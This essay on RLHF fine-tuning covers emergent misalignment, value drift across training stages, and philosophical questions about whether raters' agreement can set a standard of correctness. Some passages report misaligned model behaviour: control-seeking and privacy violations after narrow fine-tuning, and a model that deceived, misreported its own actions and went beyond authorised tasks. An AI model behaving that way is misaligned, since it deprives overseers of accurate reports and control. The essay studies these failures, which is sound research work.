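The effects of fine-tuning often extend beyond prompts like those in the training data, which suggests that it teaches more than responses to familiar prompts. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code and sometimes in languages other than English, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. But it often replied in English to requests in other languages, so following instructions had transferred better than replying in the language of the request. LIMA could hold a coherent conversation over several turns although its fine-tuning data contained no such conversations, and adding 30 of them greatly improved its performance.

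Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, is more striking evidence of general change. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on data about risky financial decisions. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

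A manner of answering would hardly explain this, because the new behaviour affects the model's advice and not just how it sounds. But the finding counts against the idea that human feedback instils durable standards, because the model had already been through ordinary fine-tuning and its good behaviour did not last after training on a narrow set of new examples.

The change does not amount to a consistent new standard either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards, so its earlier state influenced where the damage appeared. The kind of damage also depends on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which training on insecure code tended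 to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations. It adds that researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such wide effects.

Fine-tuning leaves some of the original model intact. The Llama-3.3 study extracted an internal pattern associated with honesty from the model before its narrow training and added it to the misaligned version as it ran. Depending on the technique, honesty rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, higher than in the original model, while the share of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% or 20.8%. As Lee and colleagues found with toxicity, training had changed the model's behaviour without erasing what it needed to behave in the opposite way.

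Emergent misalignment usually comes from demonstrations, not from raters' comparisons. It shows that fine-tuning can change conduct broadly, but not that ordinary ratings do.

### When a model's values form

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, separated the two by saving copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout training. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or was neutral.

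Demonstrations had an early and strong effect. The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, and 72.3% of its sampled answers on these topics were neutral. When the researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on it, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written demonstrations that leaned towards support, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points and the share of neutral ones by only one. Both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so any effect on answers about immigration was a by-product.

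The researchers next trained the models on comparisons between answers, using Anthropic's 2022 data and UltraFeedback, in which AI judges scored the answers. They tried PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm), DPO, and SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model). They conclude that this stage caused little or no change in values. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of supportive answers after training on UltraFeedback.

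| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

"Little or no change" describes the abortion figures better than the climate change figures. On climate change, two of the three methods had a larger effect than Alpaca's demonstrations had on immigration. Still, most of the changes were smaller than the 38-point shift from WildChat.

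The weak effect seems to come partly from the comparisons. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually took a similar position and differed in length, tone or style. This agrees with the Meta-led study described earlier, in which training on similar answers barely moved a model towards a target value.

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and always marked the same side as better. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised the Llama model's share of supportive answers about immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO had almost no effect in either direction, which the researchers attribute to the drift penalty, since weaker penalties allowed larger shifts. Under the ideal solution described in the first section, such one-sided comparisons would cause a large shift unless the penalty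 was very strong, so PPO probably stopped well short of that solution.

Comparisons can therefore change a model's values, but common datasets offer little opportunity for this. If two answers express the same values in different tones, the raters' choice can teach the model only about tone. The experiments used models of up to eight billion parameters, but Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern in Google's Gemini, where demonstrations drove the model's safety properties.

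### Leanings inherited from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that a reward model trained on raters' choices also keeps some leanings of the language model it is built from. They had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words from reward models built on Google's Gemma concerned relationships, and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. For those built on Meta's Llama, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned individual achievement or freedom.

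In an earlier example, one developer trained reward models on Gemma and Llama using the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom". The underlying language models differed in the same direction after pretraining alone.

Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models to see whether more comparisons would remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Overcoming it seemed to require roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In a similar experiment with Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000. Another team's reward models, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, also differed strikingly. However, that team's method is designed to preserve features of the original model,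 so it may have preserved the original model's leaning too.

The experiment shows that the same judgements from the same raters can yield different rewards. It tested only one-word answers, though, and a difference in favourite words need not produce a noticeable difference in advice. Pretraining can also have a second influence, through the drift penalty.

### The same question in other words

A model that applies a general standard should give the same answer when a question is reworded. If it supports a carbon tax when a user asks whether one is a good idea, it should also support the tax when asked whether governments should put a price on emissions.

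Testing this is difficult because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model supports the tax in 70% of its answers and opposes it in the rest, however the user phrases the question. Two answers will then conflict 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A researcher who tried each wording once would often record inconsistency, even though the wording had no effect. To distinguish the effect of wording from this variation, researchers have to ask each version many times and compare the proportions of answers that support the tax.

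Research has not settled how consistent models are. Christian and colleagues cite 2024 work by Moore, Deshpande and Yang on whether models answer questions about subjects such as euthanasia consistently across phrasings and languages. They also note disagreement over how stable models' preferences are, citing a 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell whose title describes the results of cultural tests as "randomness, not representation".

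The Meta-led study found that the values a model expresses can also shift with the language of the request. A multilingual user might welcome this as sensitivity to local culture, but a developer who checks a model's values only in English cannot assume they will be the same in other languages.

Christian and colleagues' study tested reward models on a simple rewording, with half of the 54 prompts asking for the worst thing ever instead of the greatest. A reward model that values care should score words about care highly as answers to "greatest" and poorly as answers to "worst". Gemma-based reward models showed this reversal relative to Llama-based ones. For loyalty, however, Gemma-based models ranked the relevant words higher than Llama-based ones did under both wordings, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a value.

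### What later training does

Developers usually update a model after its first round of fine-tuning, and their customers may train it further for particular jobs. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists fragility under further training as a known weakness of current alignment, and Qi and colleagues note that even training on harmless data can make a model less safe.

The formula for the ideal fine-tuned model helps explain how erosion can go unnoticed. Fine-tuning multiplies the starting model's odds of giving an answer by some factor. Suppose a pretrained model refuses a certain kind of request one time in three, so the odds of refusal are 1 to 2, and fine-tuning multiplies those odds by 1,000. The model then complies about 0.2% of the time. If later training cancels half of the adjustment, measured on a logarithmic scale, the factor drops to about 32 and compliance rises to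 6%, which a developer running a few dozen checks might easily miss. If three-quarters of the adjustment is lost, the factor is 5.6 and the model complies 26% of the time.

In this example, the model drifts back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Further training can also lead to new behaviour, as in emergent misalignment. Whether either happens depends on the new data and on whether the developer keeps training for the old behaviour alongside the new.

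A version of this problem may lie behind OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests, and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

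Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions.

We can learn little about ratings alone from this case, because training of this kind mixes demonstrations, human and AI preferences, and automatic rewards, and the public accounts do not trace the deception to any one of them. Automatic rewards for completing tasks are a plausible cause, because they can favour persistence even when a user would not have approved every step. A model can be candid in conversation and still misreport its work on a long task if its training rewarded finishing the task more than describing it accurately.

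## Can agreement among raters set a standard of correctness?

Agreement among raters can help set a standard for questions about what people find acceptable, such as whether a joke is offensive. It cannot set one for questions of fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, where it is at most evidence of the correct answer. Lasting effects of training are not enough to set a standard either, because a model can keep a habit through every later update even if nothing makes that habit correct or incorrect.

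### Earning approval and being right

Two pupils learn addition from a teacher who smiles at correct answers. One does the sums, and the other says whatever makes the teacher smile. One day both give the same wrong answer, but the teacher has misread the question and smiles. The pupil who was adding has made a mistake, even though the same answer got the other pupil the smile they wanted.

A reward model's score reflects only raters' approval. We can say that a fine-tuned model follows a standard only if we can also say that it sometimes goes wrong when it does exactly what its training rewarded.

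A description of a chatbot's habits does not set a standard of correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith meant by "+" whatever he tends to answer, 28 would be correct. We want to say that he is adding badly, and that requires a standard his habits do not set. Similarly, if a "good business plan" were whatever a chatbot tends to praise, the chatbot could never praise a bad one.

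Philosophers disagree about how much the word "correct" implies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), nearly everyone accepts that if "green" means green, it applies correctly only to green things. Some conclude that speakers ought to use it that way. Others reply that correctness only sorts statements into kinds, such as true and false. On this view, someone who jokingly tells a child that a red apple is green speaks falsely but breaks no rule set by the meaning of "green".

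Those who think correctness guides action have to limit the claim, because nobody could apply "green" to every green thing. Some therefore hold that correctness only permits a use. This weaker view is enough to start with for human-feedback fine-tuning, because a standard has to sort answers into right and wrong. Whether a model should always give the right answer is a separate question.

### Plus and quus

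Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how a person's past use of a word could determine its correct use in future. The best-known version of the problem comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

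x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions, so her past answers can't show which one she meant. Kripke calls the sceptic's proposal "absolutely wild", but he thinks some fact about her must rule it out if she meant plus. The sceptic assumes she remembers everything and knows all the relevant facts about her mind and behaviour. If she cannot find a fact that settles the matter, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one.

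She might reply that she learned a general method, such as combining two heaps and counting the result. But she has counted only finitely many heaps, and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

She might instead point to her tendency to answer 125. But tendencies include errors like Smith's, and they don't cover every number, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. A version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers fits all her tendencies. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is fragile even in places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri, so a person might have a tendency to add numbers she will never meet. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without changing its nature, while a person might need a brain the size of the universe to handle such numbers.

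Raters' verdicts also leave open how unjudged cases should be decided. Suppose a developer cares about 1,000 comparisons, and raters have judged 990 of them, always choosing the more truthful answer. The remaining ten could be decided in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, all consistent with the verdicts so far. One of these follows the rule "choose the more truthful answer". Another might follow "choose the more truthful answer, except on Icelandic tax law, where the longer answer wins". A trained reward model will follow one of these continuations, but that doesn't establish which one is correct.

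In practice, the developer can ask the raters about Icelandic tax law. That doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic. Even if the developer knew everything the raters had ever said or thought, the sceptic would still ask what made it true that they were following one rule rather than another.

### Agreement in a community

Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts that no fact about the woman alone shows that she means plus. On this account, other people may still say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and if her mistakes are not bizarre. An answer of 126 to 68 + 57 looks like a slip, while an answer of 5 suggests that she isn't adding at all. The distinction is useful in practice because it helps a shopper find a grocer who will hand over five apples when asked for five.

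On this account, agreement gives people grounds for treating one another as following a shared rule. Any of them can break that rule, and a vote does not make 125 the right answer.

Raters meet Kripke's condition for some judgements. They nearly always marked down a reply to the wrong request, so a rater who preferred such replies would seem to have misunderstood the task. Across whole datasets, though, two raters usually make the same choice only 60% to 77% of the time, and disagreement this common doesn't suggest that the dissenting rater misunderstood. Kripke's test therefore supports the claim that raters share a notion of what makes a reply relevant, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they share a notion of what makes one reply better than another.

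Boghossian objects that Kripke's solution relies on the kind of fact it gives up. "Say that someone means plus only if her answers agree with ours" is itself a rule, and people can follow or break it only if something determines what it requires. The sceptic can ask whether the community means "agree", or "agree until next year and differ afterwards". If no fact settles that, the community has the same problem the woman had.

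George Wilson, by contrast, reads Kripke as allowing facts about meaning, which people settle over time instead of fixing in advance. Something like this happens when raters meet a new kind of request and work out with the developer whether "harmless" covers it. Critics object that Wilson's view may reduce correctness to whatever people come to say.

Smith's problem also arises for groups. If a whole town forgot to carry, everyone would agree that 19 + 19 is 28. Either the town is adding incorrectly, and something other than its agreement sets the standard, or it is correctly using a different function, and a town that agrees could never be wrong. The second option is hard to accept when raters all miss the same false claim.

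### Does feedback tie a model to the world?

Perhaps the world sets the standard of correctness, and raters only connect the model to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend a view of this kind in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask how the output of a model trained only on text can be about the world without depending on a reader's interpretation. They leave aside whether models understand anything.

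They draw on theories of mental representation to look for two links between a model and the world. One is causal and runs through the people who wrote the training text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on a similar link, because they know of it only from what others have said or written.

The other link is historical, in that learning or selection must have given the model a function whose success depends on how the world is. Pretraining gives it the function of predicting the next token, which it can fulfil by matching text. Human-feedback fine-tuning adds another function, because developers ask raters to reward truthful answers. A fine-tuned model that makes a false statement has therefore failed at something its training shaped it to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the model need not succeed often. Prey animals' alarm represents a predator even though they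 frequently react when none is there.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what made a behaviour persist. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit persisted because those things were usually flies. So a frog that catches something else has failed, even if what it caught looked like a fly.

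Williams then imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people have heard about it. A model with only pretraining still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", because that remains the most likely continuation in human writing, but a model whose task is to give true answers fails if it gives the same answer. Williams argues that human feedback can give a model this task, since it tends to select against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate.

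He leaves open whether models use internal structures that match the world. He discusses an experiment in which Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) shifted two models' internal activity away from the pattern associated with a city's real coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. But neither model had received human feedback, and the experiment did not test whether patterns of word use could explain the result equally well.

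### When the reward goes to what seems true

Both arguments assume that raters rewarded true answers because they were true. But raters can reward only what they believe, and they often approve persuasive false answers. This undermines the comparison with the frog. Only real food could keep the frog's habit going, because a pellet that looks like a fly does not feed it, whereas a convincing false answer earns a model the full reward.

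Williams's own example, in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, can illustrate the problem. Raters who had not yet heard the news would reward "Warsaw" and penalise "Kraków", because the false answer would still seem true to them.

One such error would not defeat the argument. If the raters were right about nearly every other capital, truth would still be a good explanation of why training favoured the answers it did. "Warsaw" would be a mistake that happened to be rewarded, like the wrong answer that made the teacher smile.

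The argument fails on subjects where truth makes no difference to the reward. Suppose raters approve 95% of true answers about capitals and 5% of false ones. Truth raises the chance of approval by 90 percentage points, so it can explain what training reinforced. Now suppose they approve 70% of answers about drug interactions, whether true or false. Training on their approval doesn't tend to favour the true ones. Judged by what made the behaviour persist, the function the model has acquired on that subject is to sound right, which a plausible falsehood can do.

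The argument therefore holds for only some subjects, and it is strongest where raters can check the answers. Its defenders could reply that the developer's purpose gives the model its function. A slow clock still has the function of telling the time, and a model that developers meant to be truthful may have the function of telling the truth even if its raters were easily fooled. Coelho Mollo and Millière do compare the design choices behind a model with those behind other artefacts. But if this reply is right, the standard comes from the developer's purpose rather than the raters' rewards.

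In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) rejects the argument for a different reason. He thinks fine-tuning is too marginal a stage to decide whether a model has intentionality, the property of being about something. People wonder whether models mean what they write because they perform so impressively, and most of that performance comes from pretraining. GPT-3, for example, outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks without any fine-tuning.

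A small stage of training can still change what a model is for. Fine-tuning is also less marginal than it was, since developers now use much more reinforcement learning. But Grindrod's objection does expose an awkward consequence. A pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy can both write "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", and it would be strange if only one of those sentences were about Poland.

Grindrod himself proposes that a model's words have meaning because they belong to a language people already use. "Birmingham" refers to the city because people have an established practice of using the name that way, and a model can join that practice. On the theory of names he takes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a model can use a name meaningfully but cannot be one of its "producers", the people whose direct dealings with the thing named sustain the practice. If Grindrod is right, the sentence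 about Warsaw is true or false by a standard that the raters did not set, and their feedback affects only how often the model meets it.

### Taking part in norms

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), the computational linguist David Schlangen argues that language rests on public standards that its users accept as binding but can also dispute and renegotiate. In his view, a language user therefore has to take part in these norms as well as conform to them.

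A model trained on raters' comparisons receives verdicts without reasons and can't challenge them. By contrast, when a manager tells a new employee that her message wasn't "urgent", she can ask why, or point out that he used the word for something similar last week.

Letting models interact with a community may not be a remedy, since model agents in experiments by Wynn and colleagues failed to learn a community's norms that way. Even if they had succeeded, that would not have settled Schlangen's question, because an agent could learn every norm in a community and still have no standing to hold anyone else to them.

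### What are raters being asked to do?

Whether agreement can set a standard also depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. In the extension role, raters judge as the designers would if they had time. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they decide on the public's behalf, and the designers have reason to comply even if they disagree.

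| Role | Who should rate | What disagreement means | Is agreement the right check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Some raters have misread what the designers want | Yes, especially agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Some raters are mistaken | Yes, though they may share a mistake |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | The community is divided | No |
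| Authority | A random, representative sample | The public's representatives want different things | No |

The right response to the same votes can therefore depend on the raters' role. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a song lyric offensive. If the raters are extending the designers' judgement, the designers can read the lyric and overrule either side. If they are showing what the community thinks, the finding is the 60/40 split, which a label of "offensive" would hide. If they have authority, the majority may decide how the model should treat the lyric, but Coyne notes that this needs a further argument about fairness.

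He matches the roles to different questions. Extension suits the choice between an excited and a neutral tone, because a company has a claim over how its own product sounds. Evidence suits questions of fact, such as a medicine's dosage, and questions about a community's views, such as whether it is offensive to repeat words from popular music. He uses authority for the question of whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Representatives of the public could legitimately decide whether the model answers, but their vote could not change who won.

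Agreement comes closest to setting a standard when the question is about a community's own views. What a community finds offensive depends on what its members think, so they can't all be wrong about it the way Smith's town is wrong about arithmetic. A single rater can still be wrong, for instance if she assumes that a word is harmless because nobody she knows objects to it. But the raters have to represent the community. Otherwise, if 40 contractors agree that a word is offensive, their agreement shows only what those contractors think.

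Authority is harder to establish. Coyne argues that raters need to be a random or representative group and that the developer probably has to agree to be bound by their judgements. OpenAI kept the final decision in its collective alignment project, so by this test the roughly 1,000 participants supplied evidence but did not exercise authority. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents decisions it still controls as the judgement of experts or the public.

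Existing projects often mix the roles. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened candidates partly by agreement with their own labels, which fits the extension role. But their instructions to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" did not make clear whether raters should apply the company's policy, their own view or the public's. Coyne suggests that instructions like these may partly explain why raters often disagree.

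The suggestion is plausible but untested. A developer could test it by giving three similar groups of raters the same answers and asking one group which answer best fits company policy, another which most people would find less offensive, and the third which the model should be allowed to give. If raters within each group agreed more than raters given only the vague instruction, unclear roles would be part of the explanation.

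Raters can coherently combine some roles. If the designers want to follow the community's views, raters extend the designers' judgement by reporting what the community thinks. A jury's verdict can carry weight both because juries tend to find the truth and because random selection gives them the authority to decide. But a developer cannot coherently give raters independent authority and then remove those who disagree with the developer.

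Coyne recommends collecting judgements of each quality of an answer separately. For an answer about a drug, pharmacists could judge the dose, and raters trained in the company's style could judge the tone. Someone would still have to decide how much a reassuring tone should count against a small error in the dose. Coyne replies that this decision can also be a matter for extension, evidence or authority, but the developer would still have to choose who makes it.
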